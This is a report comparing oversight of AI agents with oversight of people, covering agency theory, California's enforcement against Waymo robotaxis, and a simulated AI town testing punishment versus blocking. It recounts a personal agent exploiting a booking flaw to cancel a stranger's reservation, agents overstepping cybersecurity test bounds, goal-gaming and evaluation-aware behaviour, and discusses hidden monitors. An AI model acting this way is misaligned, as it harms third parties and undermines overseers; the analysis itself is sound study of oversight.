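# Oversight of AI agents and oversight of people: how the mechanisms differ, and what happens when AI agents do the overseeing

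## What oversight of people relies on, and what changes with AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. For example, an agent asked to book a place in a gym class might open the booking site, see that the class is full and look for another way to get a place. A chatbot that only answers a question is not an agent. Most agents now in use combine a large language model, the kind of AI that also powers chatbots, with software that turns the model's text into actions and returns the results to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and begins again.

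Companies use AI agents to write software, answer customers and sort documents, work that people used to do under supervision. People in those jobs may hold licences, answer to managers, face audits and end up in court. These checks work tolerably well because people keep the same identity from one year to the next, want things, work at a human pace and make mistakes that are mostly independent of one another's. AI agents need not have any of these traits. A further difficulty is that some organisations have begun to give AI agents oversight roles, in which they judge, investigate or make rules for others.

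The principal is the person or organisation that an agent, human or AI, acts for. The operator is the organisation that runs an AI agent and can change or stop it. These may be different parties. When a traveller books through a travel company's AI assistant, the traveller is the principal and the company is the operator. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, and many instances of the same model can run at once.

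Oversight, in the wide sense, means watching what an agent does, judging it, and being able to correct or stop it. Laws and standards use the word loosely. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) drew on the management literature to propose a narrower usage, in which "control" acts before or during the work to stop failures, while "oversight" reviews what happened or sets policy. In their terms, a speed limiter in a lorry is control, and an inspector who reads the lorry's records at the end of the month does oversight. The wide sense covers both. Sanctions and prevention also differ in timing. A sanction is a penalty imposed on an agent after it breaks a rule, and deterrence is the drop in violations that results when agents expect sanctions. Prevention makes the forbidden action impossible.

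### The principal-agent problem

The owner of a cleaning firm, for example, might send an employee to clean empty offices at night. The owner wants the offices clean, while the employee wants the wage and, understandably, an easy shift. In the morning the owner can see that the desks are tidy but not whether anyone cleaned behind the radiators. If a client complains, the owner cannot tell whether the employee did a poor job or the offices were muddier than usual. An employee paid by the hour loses no money by working slowly, and one paid per office earns more by rushing. The owner can drop in unannounced, but each visit takes up an evening, and watching every shift would take about as much time as doing the cleaning.

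In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal hands a task to an agent whose aims differ from the principal's and whose conduct the principal cannot fully see. Agency costs are the losses from those differing aims plus the money the principal spends on contracts and checks to limit those losses. Better contracts and checks can lower the total but rarely bring it to zero, because past some point an extra check costs more than it saves.

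In the law-review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies this theory to AI, together with the common law on people who act for others. Kolt finds the same problems: the agent knows things the principal does not, has discretion, may not be loyal, and may pass work on to others. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms and methods are acceptable, when the agent should check back with the user, or whether it may hire help. A human employee fills such gaps with common sense and some concern for keeping the job. How an AI agent fills them depends on its alignment, the degree to which it pursues what its principals intend. Kolt treats the alignment problem as a new form of the principal-agent problem.

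### Six tools and what they rest on

Principals have various tools for dealing with the problem. Each depends on a fact about people so ordinary that it rarely appears in contracts or statutes.

| Tool | How it works with people | What it takes for granted | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (licences, references, interviews) | The principal judges a record before handing over the task | Whoever earned the record will do the work | An operator can put a different model behind the same name |
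| Incentives (bonuses, profit shares) | The agent gains when the principal gains | The agent wants something for itself | By default an AI agent has no use for pay |
| Monitoring (supervisors, audits) | Another person watches or samples the work | Work goes at a pace a person can follow | Actions can outrun any reader |
| Sanctions (fines, dismissal, prison) | Fear of the cost keeps agents within the rules | The agent minds the cost and will still exist to bear it | Neither holds by default |
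| Separation of duties | One person proposes, another approves | Two people seldom make the same mistake on the same case | Two instances of one model may well do so |
| Appeal | Someone else looks at the decision again | The reviewer errs independently, has time, and can undo the result | Holds only if the reviewer is independent and the action reversible |

A medical licence is useful because the person who passed the examinations is the same person who sees the patients, this year and next. An instance of an AI model may end after a few minutes, while fifty others carry on under the same name. Reid and colleagues call agent identities "transient", and a record of good conduct means little until someone decides whether it describes the instance, the model or the operator.

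Sanctions deter a breach when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If a breach brings a gain *g*, the authorities catch a fraction *p* of breaches, and the penalty is *S*, a self-interested person who is indifferent to risk follows the rule when *p* × *S* is greater than *g*. A passenger who would save €3 by riding without a ticket, with a one-in-ten chance of a €60 fine, faces an expected fine of €6 and buys the ticket. A fine takes nothing that an AI agent values, so for the agent *p* × *S* may stay at zero however large the fine is and however many inspectors there are. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money." The operator does care about money, so a fine on the operator can still deter, but the operator may not have known what the agent was doing.

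Agents can also act too fast for people to monitor. An agent that takes one action a second takes 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. A reviewer who needs thirty seconds for each action can check 960 in that time, so reviewing everything one agent does would take thirty people, and the agent would no longer save any work. Kolt finds the idea of using other AI agents as monitors promising but risky, because the monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch.

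That weakness also affects separation of duties. If two clerks each miss one error in twenty, and miss them independently, one error in 400 gets past both. If the second clerk is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, one in twenty still gets past both, and the second check reassures people without catching any more errors.

People tend to add appeal last, as a backstop. Manheim and Homewood class it as remedial, along with liability and the later correction of wrong decisions. Appeal requires a reviewer with enough time and a different way of looking at the case, and a result that an order can still reverse. A bank can reopen a refused loan application, but an appeal may not undo the harm from a missed operation, whether a person or an AI agent made the decision.

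### Competence, motivation and wrong goals

Kolt concludes that incentive schemes fit AI agents badly because the agents lack self-interest. Following the philosopher Matthew Oliver, Kolt argues that training an agent to value its own money would create the conflict of interest that the law of agency exists to manage, because the agent would have a reason to favour itself over its principal. Similarly, an agent that valued its own freedom, and so could be threatened with confinement, would have a reason to resist being switched off.

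Kolt also objects that incentives address the wrong problem. Human agents often do harm through disloyalty, as when a chief executive enriches himself at the shareholders' expense. AI agents, Kolt argues, often do harm because they "lack competence, not motivation", as when a customer-service agent gets an unfamiliar question and misstates the company's policy.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts a 2025 trial that fits this description well. The AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, with instructions to stock it, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers of speciality drinks, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and once proposed to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In a later trial at the offices of the *Wall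 Street Journal*, an improved system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Offering either system a share of the profits would not have made it run the shop better.

The incidents of summer 2026 are harder to fit into this account. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian man who asked his personal agent, which ran on Claude, whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check whether a user had the right to cancel someone else's reservation. It tested the weakness by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved its user up to third. The man, who had not told it to remove anyone, immediately asked it to restore the reservation, but it could not. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent had already used a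 security flaw to book him into classes months beyond the system's normal limit.

A less capable agent would have reported that the class was full, but this one treated a stranger's booking as an obstacle. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, similarly presented the incident as an example of goal misalignment and unintended behaviour (ASD, 2026). In the same months, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had overstepped the tests' bounds and acted against real organisations or people. Lu and Bengio interpreted the agents' written reasoning in many of these cases as showing that they had some sense of doing wrong and explained it away.

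The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways a capable system can come to pursue the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the goal a developer or user states poorly captures the one they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, then moved the coin. The agent still navigated well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

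Kolt's conclusion about incentives still holds, since the gym agent stood to gain nothing from the cancellation and no bonus or fine would have influenced it. But incompetence explains only some of the failures, and Kolt's own article describes another kind. Kolt warns that an agent running an online shop might make its profit by dubious means, and cites an experiment in which more capable agents exploited flaws in their stated goals, scoring higher than weaker agents on the official measure but lower on what the designers wanted. If that pattern is general, better models will produce fewer failures like the vending-machine case, and a larger share of the remaining failures will be like the gym case. The proportions are uncertain because there are only a handful of incidents, most of them from unusual tests. The gym case also involved some incompetence, since a careful agent would have checked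 that it could restore a reservation before cancelling it.

### What becomes easier

An employer judges a candidate from an interview, some references and perhaps a trial week. The operator of an AI agent can gather much more evidence by running the agent through the same job thousands of times, with variations, before deploying it. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 3,000 such trials would put it below about one in 1,000.

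The figure holds only for work that resembles the trials. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a request, and Lu and Bengio warn that a capable agent might detect an evaluation and behave differently during it. Even a low failure rate produces many failures at high volume, since an agent that handles 100,000 requests a day and fails on one in 1,000 fails 100 times a day.

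Records of what an AI agent does can also be more complete than records of what an employee does, because software can log every command the agent issues and every reply it gets. Manheim and Homewood point out that auditing logs helps only if the auditors can work out from them what happened. The log must also be inaccessible to the agent, so Lu and Bengio propose a separate monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel. The monitor is harder for the agent to detect because it sends the agent no queries and writes nothing to storage that the agent can open.

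An operator can reverse changes in an AI agent in a way that a manager cannot with an employee. The operator can restore an earlier version of the agent or alter the current one, and the change reaches every instance that runs on it. Each alteration makes earlier test results less reliable, because they describe the agent before the change. A larger limit is that restoring an agent does not undo the effects of its actions. If the man in Australia had deleted his assistant that same evening, the stranger would still have lost the place. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems can halt them in a safe state, by a stop button or something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues point out, in discussing this requirement, that an automatic shutdown needs someone to foresee the events that should trigger it, and that a rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may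 not exist after an irreversible action.

### Extending old rules or building new ones

Some writers on AI agents want to extend the rules that organisations already have, while others want new mechanisms. Kolt mostly favours new mechanisms. He finds that incentives, monitoring and enforcement have no simple equivalents for AI agents, so he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible to those who govern them and to settle who is liable for harm. The case for extending existing rules is that organisations have centuries of practice in coordinating imperfect actors, and that a company can apply a rule it already understands immediately, without waiting for a legislature or a standards body.

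Reid and colleagues distinguish existing controls that organisations can extend to AI agents from problems that are new. The controls they list are giving each role only the permissions it needs, ensuring that whoever starts an important action cannot also approve it, keeping audit trails, and checking suppliers before relying on them. The new problems they list are failures that spread faster than a person can step in, flaws that repeat identically across many instances, identities that do not last, messages between agents that drift beyond what people can read, and the loss of dismissal and liability as deterrents. They also hold that an identifiable person should answer for each agent, as a manager answers for a team. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding only principals accountable will not be enough, because AI agents already promote goals of their own.

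The division is sensible, and it roughly follows a difference in how the rules work. A rule that limits what an actor can do works regardless of the actor's motives. If the gym's system had checked who owned each reservation, the cancellation would have failed whatever the agent was trying to do, and whether or not a person had typed the command. Rules that work through what an actor wants or fears depend on the actor's nature.

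Reid and colleagues list separation of duties among the practices that carry over, but their own point about copied flaws weakens that claim. If a company has one instance of a model propose a payment and another instance of the same model approve it, the company technically follows the rule but may lose most of the protection. The practice carries over if the approver is a person, or a system different enough to fail on different cases.

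Oversight also depends on who owns the agents. A company can impose its rules on every agent it runs. Where several companies share a platform, each depends on terms that all of them accept. On the open internet, an agent meets strangers with no common authority over them. Reid and colleagues find that any single organisation has less control at each of these steps. The gym encountered an agent on the open internet. It had no contract with the agent's maker and did not know that an agent was using its site.

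### Legitimacy as a right and as acceptance

When an AI agent holds an oversight role, people can ask whether it judges well and also what entitles it to judge them. The second question is about legitimacy, a word with two senses. In one, legitimacy is a right to exercise authority, which others have a duty to obey because the overseer gained the power properly and keeps within its limits. In the other, it means that the people under the authority accept it. Philosophers mostly argue about the right, while sociologists since Max Weber have studied the acceptance. Either can exist without the other. For example, a properly appointed tax inspector may work in a town that despises the office, and a usurper may be popular without having a right to rule.

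Being accurate is not enough to secure either. An English case of 1852 shows this for the right to decide. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had ruled in favour of a canal company in which he held shares. The House of Lords set aside his decree, although none of the judges thought the shares had influenced him. It then considered the merits and reached the same result. His ruling was correct, but he had no right to make it, because no one may judge a case in which he has an interest.

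An AI agent that inspects restaurants might agree with a panel of experts 99 times in 100. That alone wouldn't give it the right to close a kitchen, which depends on whether a law grants it that power, who is responsible for its errors, and where the owner can contest a finding. Nor would it guarantee that owners accept the agent's decisions. An owner who loses her licence cannot tell from an average whether the decision in her own case was a mistake. She may want reasons, and a hearing before someone who is open to persuasion. She may also distrust the company that built the agent, with or without good grounds, and a statute giving the agent the power to close her kitchen might not reduce that distrust.

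## Traffic penalties for cars without drivers

Traffic law regulates people through licences, monitoring and sanctions, and police in several American cities now have to apply it to cars without drivers. A driverless taxi counts as an AI agent because it chooses its own speed, lane and turns to take a passenger across town. Each car runs one instance of the driving software, and the company that runs the fleet is the operator.

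### How the rules work on a human driver

A learner in California has to pass a written test and a road test. The tests keep unsafe beginners off the road, and preparing for them teaches learners the rules. Once licensed, drivers have a licence to lose, and their offences anywhere in the state go on a single record.

A ticket penalises a driver soon after an offence. Besides the fine, the driver may lose a morning in court and pay more for insurance. Points also bring the driver closer to suspension with each further offence. Most moving violations in California add one point to the record, and a driver who collects four points in twelve months, six in twenty-four or eight in thirty-six can have their licence suspended. So a driver with three points has more reason to slow down than one with none, although both would pay the same fine. Suspension takes drivers off the road when fines and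 points haven't changed their behaviour, or at least makes it an offence for them to keep driving.

Traffic penalties rely on the same person breaking the rule, paying the fine, remembering it and driving again. When a driverless car breaks a rule, the company pays the fine. The engineers who could change the car's behaviour may be in another state, working on software that thousands of other cars also run.

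### The U-turn in San Bruno

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. It belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and there was nobody inside to ticket. The police explained on social media that their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'," Newsday reported. State law at the time required officers to issue tickets for moving violations to drivers or operators, according to Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*.

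The officers contacted the company instead. According to the trucking magazine Land Line, they hoped "the reprogramming" would keep the car from making more illegal moves. This was reasonable, because new software might change how the car drove, which a ticket would not have done.

Parking law never had this gap, because a parking ticket attaches to the car and its owner pays. Waymo's parking record is therefore a rough test of how ordinary fines affect a fleet operator. The company received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The weekly average rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026. The fleet also grew over that period, so the number of tickets per car may have risen or fallen, but the fines did not stop the illegal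 parking. They came to $957,008 from January 2025 to mid-July 2026, or roughly $115 a ticket, and a company may accept fines of that size as a cost of stopping where it is convenient.

The tickets also cluster by violation and location, which suggests a common cause. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that about a quarter were for stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses, and that 577 came from a single stretch near Pier 39. In Austin, Texas, one parking habit accounted for 64 of Waymo's 83 tickets (Carscoops, *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*, 2026).

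### The notice of noncompliance

California's legislature had already passed a law to deal with moving violations, Assembly Bill 1777, and the procedure took effect on 1 July 2026. It moves the consequence from the car to the company, which the state's rules call the manufacturer. A memo to the industry, the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), gives most of the steps. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

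1. A police officer who sees an apparent traffic violation may issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. If the officer has stopped the car, the notice goes in the place where the car carries its registration and insurance papers, or to a company employee who comes to the scene. The officer may also tell the company's remote operator that a notice is coming. If there was no traffic stop, the officer provides the notice to the company at an address it has filed in advance.
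2. The officer can mark the notice for priority review if the car's driving reasonably seemed to create a danger or a risk of injury to others.
3. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer asked for priority review.
4. The DMV investigates and decides what the company has to put right, according to a department statement in The Washington Times (2026).
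5. If the company cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. It may do the same if the company fails to send in a notice on time.

The permit is a company's equivalent of a driving licence. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) describes rules that require a company to test first with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles at each stage for cars and other light vehicles. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. Once the company has a permit, the DMV can limit the size of its fleet and where, in what weather and how fast its vehicles drive, whereas a human driver's licence allows few such adjustments.

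The police notify the permit holder, which has the software and the records, so they never have to decide which engineer or line of code caused a violation. This arrangement relies on the company to pass on complaints about itself, which is presumably why it can lose its permit for filing late.

There seems to be no public count of the notices that police have issued since July, so outsiders can't tell how often officers use the procedure or what the DMV does with an ordinary notice. More is known about how the department uses its permit powers. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another moved to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, as Associated Press' *California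 bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. The ban lasts until the company shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It continues to carry passengers on other streets.

The department cited the incidents as its reason, and it is unclear whether officers had issued notices for them. The order treats the fleet as a single driver. If three people drove into a closed lane, the police would ticket those three and let other motorists keep using the freeway. The DMV had reason to treat Waymo differently, because the rest of its cars might well have made the same mistake there.

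### One flaw in 3,067 cars

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how a fault enters a fleet and how an operator tries to remove it. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop signs are out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past buses showing these signals in Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo explained the cause in a filing with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Its software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear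 the path. All 3,067 cars with the software had the flaw.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the formal recall on 10 December, when all the cars had already been fixed. The company knew of twelve citations connected with the flaw and no collisions.

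No employer could correct human drivers that quickly. If all 3,067 drivers at a bus company had picked up the same bad habit, the company would need months to retrain them, and some would slip back. But that many human drivers would be unlikely to pick up the same habit in the same month. The flaw arrived in an update delivered the same way as the one that was supposed to remove it, and the damage from any shared flaw grows with the fleet. Maxwell reports that Waymo plans to go from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in fourteen months. At the same rate of error per car, a flaw of this kind would then produce five times as many violations before anyone fixed it.

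The twelve citations also show why a points system would be hard to apply to driverless cars. If each car were treated as a separate driver, there would be one citation for every 256 cars, so few cars would have a point and probably none would reach a suspension. If the software counted as one driver, with a point for each citation, it would have collected twelve points in about seven weeks, three times California's limit of four in a year. That would be unfairly harsh, because the software drives as much as thousands of people. A rate of violations per mile would make more sense, and California's new rules require companies to report the miles their vehicles travel.

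### Whether the violations stopped

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin after the company updated their software. In a letter that autumn, the school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November to reassure the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the correction, since the rollout took until 17 November, but the January cases occurred after it was complete. The district's total had reached 24 by the middle of that month, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Five more violations in about seven weeks, including the Christmas holiday, are too few to tell whether the update lowered the rate.

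*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators at the NTSB, describes one of the January cases. A Waymo car with no passengers met a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January. It was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars when the software is unsure, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

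The November correction dealt with a car that pulled away because it calculated that it was blocking the bus. In January the car waited and sent a query to a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer. The two failures look the same to someone on the bus but need different remedies. The second probably requires changing how assistants are trained or what they can see on their screens. People also break this law often, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. But each of their drivers made a separate decision, so the other four would have learned little from a ticket to one of them.

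Waymo's problems with construction zones followed a similar course. After several of its cars drove into freeway work zones on 18 May 2026, the company paused its freeway service, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It later resumed freeway service, and the closure near Burlingame followed in November. The DMV's spokesperson told KQED that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). An operator can update every car within days, but it learns whether the update works only from the situations the cars meet afterwards.

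### The British approach

The United Kingdom has settled more fully, at least on paper, who is responsible for the driving. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for the way the vehicle drives. A person at the controls while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge" and does not commit an offence if the car, for example, runs a red light.

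The protection covers how the car drives, including its signals and lights, but not the condition or qualifications of the person in the seat, so someone who is drunk or has no licence can still commit an offence. After taking back control, the person must drive as carefully as a competent driver would. The Act provides for licensed operators for cars that need nobody at the controls.

Ministers can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, with an urgent procedure for dangerous cases and a right of appeal. They can also impose civil sanctions, including fines on the company. According to the law firm CMS's commentary *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, they can issue a redress notice when a company breaks a requirement and road users suffer loss, damage or even "annoyance". British ministers can therefore both threaten the authorisation and make the company pay for an individual failure,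 while California's notice requires no payment. There is little experience to compare, because the main provisions were not in force when the Act passed, and Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* still described full implementation as lying ahead in September 2026.

### Whether a notice is weaker than a ticket

Critics of California's procedure object that a company whose driverless car runs a red light receives only a notice, while a human driver would be fined. The motoring site WheelFront described the new rules as "Not tickets. Not fines. Notices." Others complained, according to Land Line, that the statute did not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to pass it on. Under regulations the DMV has since issued, a company that files a notice late can lose its permit. The DMV still has discretion over how to respond to the notice itself, and may investigate without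 requiring anything of the company.

Phil Ting, the assemblymember who wrote the bill, replied that enough notices would give the DMV the data to track safety and adjust permits. On this view the fine hardly matters, because a few hundred dollars is significant to a commuter but almost nothing to Waymo. Limiting where Waymo's cars may go, however, threatens its business.

The reply is right about the size of the penalty, and Waymo's parking record supports it. But deterrence also depends on how likely the penalty is. Suppose one notice in 1,000 led to an order that cost a company $5 million in lost fares. The average notice would then cost it $5,000, far more than a ticket. If the DMV acted on notices much more rarely, each would cost little more than the paperwork. Without a count of notices and outcomes, nobody outside the department can tell which case is closer to the truth. A modest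 fine on every notice would set a minimum penalty, and the DMV could still restrict permits.

The freeway order is the best evidence that permit powers have force. It took effect six days after the Burlingame incident and binds Waymo only in California, but the company took its driverless cars off freeways in every market where it had been using them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Austin's school district had no comparable power. It asked Waymo to stop driving when children board and leave their buses, and was still asking in January. Californian cities also lack this power, because the state controls the permits. In September 2026 San Diego's council voted unanimously to urge the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City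 Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026).

Even a heavy penalty can only get an operator to do what it is able to do. After May, a service pause, a recall and DMV scrutiny gave Waymo strong reasons to keep its cars out of construction zones, but three of them still drove into one in November. A larger fine might have led to more engineering effort, but it's hard to believe the company lacked motivation. Until the fault is fixed, the freeway ban protects road workers by keeping the cars away from them, which is more prevention than deterrence.

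Penalizing the operator instead of a driver also requires that the authorities can find the operator. Waymo owns its cars, holds a permit, and has given the police an address for notices. When an AI agent altered a gym's waitlist, the gym had none of this information about the agent or the company behind it. Some legal scholars would give such agents a registered identity and assets of their own, so that the authorities could identify an agent and collect a penalty from it.

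## Punishment and prevention in a simulated town of AI agents

When a driverless car breaks a rule, the penalty falls on the company behind it. Researchers have also tried punishing AI agents themselves, in simulations where they can rerun the same few days under different rules. In November 2026, three researchers reported on a simulated town that they had run with no enforcement, with two kinds of punishment, and with a system that blocked crimes before they took effect. Blocking stopped every crime, while punishment had no visible effect on the agent that committed most of the crimes. The failure of punishment is harder to explain than the success of blocking.

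### When punishment deters

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) bases an economic theory of crime on the condition that punishment deters a crime only if its probability times its severity exceeds the gain (*p* × *S* > *g*). In this theory, people offend if they expect to gain more than they would by using the same time and resources for something else. Criminals have the same basic motivation as everyone else under it, but face different potential gains and losses.

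The probability *p* is the product of the probabilities that someone reports the offence, that the authorities then find the offender, and that they prove the case. If victims report half of all thefts and the police solve a fifth of those, a thief faces punishment for one theft in ten. Better detective work can't raise that above one in two unless victims report more thefts.

In the formula, doubling either certainty or severity doubles the expected penalty, but people do not respond to the two equally. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice, describes the certainty of being caught as "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment."

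Nagin reviews the evidence for this in *Deterrence*. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18 and move to the adult courts, but researchers found almost no drop in offending at that age. In a randomised trial of people who owed court fines, however, the imminent threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay. One explanation is that an arrest has consequences of its own, such as the disapproval of family and friends, whatever the sentence.

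Nagin finds that sending people to prison, rather than giving them a penalty they serve outside it, either has no effect on their later offending or slightly increases it. The threat of a penalty may therefore keep many people from offending even if the penalty itself does little to change those who receive it.

### A town without enforcement

The town in the 2026 study is a rebuilt version of an earlier one. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten AI agents in a simulated town with a library, a town hall and a police station for 15 days. Each agent had a name, a profession and a written profile. The agents could talk, publish, vote on laws and pay each other. They could also punch, steal and burn down buildings. Their instructions described these acts as criminal, but nobody enforced the prohibitions.

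The researchers tested five versions of the town, all with the same ten profiles, and changed only the AI models behind them. They ran each version several times and reported one representative run of each. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and committed no crimes. With Grok 4.1 Fast, violence and theft began on the first day, and all ten agents died within four days. The Gemini 3 Flash agents all survived but kept committing crimes until the end. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but died. In the town that mixed the four models, three agents survived.

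### Four ways to treat a crime

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, asked what enforcement would change. The software behind the original town was not public, so they built their own version, CoordX World, from the published prompts, profiles and logs. It had 39 tools, compared with the original's more than 120, and its runs lasted two or three simulated days. All ten agents ran on one Grok model, which they chose as the hardest case. They pre-registered four studies, fixing their hypotheses and methods before the 79 main runs.

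Each living agent took one turn per simulated hour. Four of its tools let it commit crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. From the second study on, punching or intimidating someone also earned an agent 80 points of Influence, a score that determined its pay for a shift of work. The researchers had tried several reward sizes and kept the lowest that produced at least ten crimes a day when nobody enforced the rules.

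In the baseline version, if one agent intimidates another in the street, the engine (the program that runs the town) carries out the action and the offender collects the reward.

In the witness version, the victim or a bystander can report a crime. If the report matches a crime that took place, the engine upholds it with a probability equal to the rate at which police in New South Wales, Australia, clear up similar crimes between people. That rate is 48.6% for intimidation, 30% for punching, 21.1% for stealing and 6.5% for arson. The engine penalizes the offender as soon as it upholds a report.

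In the record version, every action becomes an entry that nobody can alter afterwards, with a digital signature that proves who wrote it. The engine checks each crime report against these entries and upholds every report of a crime that took place.

In the refusal version, the system checks each signed entry against a rule before the action takes effect. The rule rejects all four crime tools, so the intimidation never happens. In each version, the agents' instructions truthfully describe how enforcement works.

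### What refusal and punishment achieved

In the eight runs with refusal in the first two studies, the system rejected all 124 attempted crimes. This is expected of a program that rejects commands, and it didn't depend on what the agents wanted or believed. Refusal didn't guarantee a healthy town, since seven agents died after running out of energy in one of the runs.

In one variation of the first study, the system signed every action but neither refused nor punished anything, and the town fared no better than the baseline, so a log protects people only if someone acts on it. In a second variation, the system allowed a limited number of each crime. In one run, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching, so a rule that blocks only the most common offence may lead agents to commit a different one instead.

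Punishment did much worse. The table gives totals over five runs of each version. Each run lasted three simulated days in Study 2 and two in Study 3. Anchor is one of the ten agents.

| Version | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, baseline | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Study 2, witness | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Study 2, record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
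| Study 2, refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study 3, witness | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Study 3, record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In Study 2, there was more crime with either kind of punishment than with no enforcement. But agents could file a report only at the police station, and few victims went there. In Study 3, they could report from anywhere. Reports rose to about one for every three crimes, and the record version had fewer crimes than the witness version in four of five paired runs.

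The engine upheld 42% of reports in the witness version of Study 3 and 92% in the record version. This gap mostly reflects the settings, because the researchers set the chance of proving a crime at less than half with witnesses and at 100% with the record. The record version fell short of 100% because three reports matched no crime. The share of all crimes that led to an upheld report also depended on the agents. It was 14% (21 of 154) with witnesses and 31% (36 of 118) with the record. The record more than doubled an offender's risk of punishment, but most crimes still went unpunished because nobody reported them.

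The penalties did not slow the agents that received them. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, so the agent typically offended again on its next turn. After 49 of the 57 sanctions in Study 3, the same agent committed another crime. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to offend. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes.

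Reporting was also risky. In Study 3, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Refusal avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to report a crime.

### Whether Anchor could have been deterred

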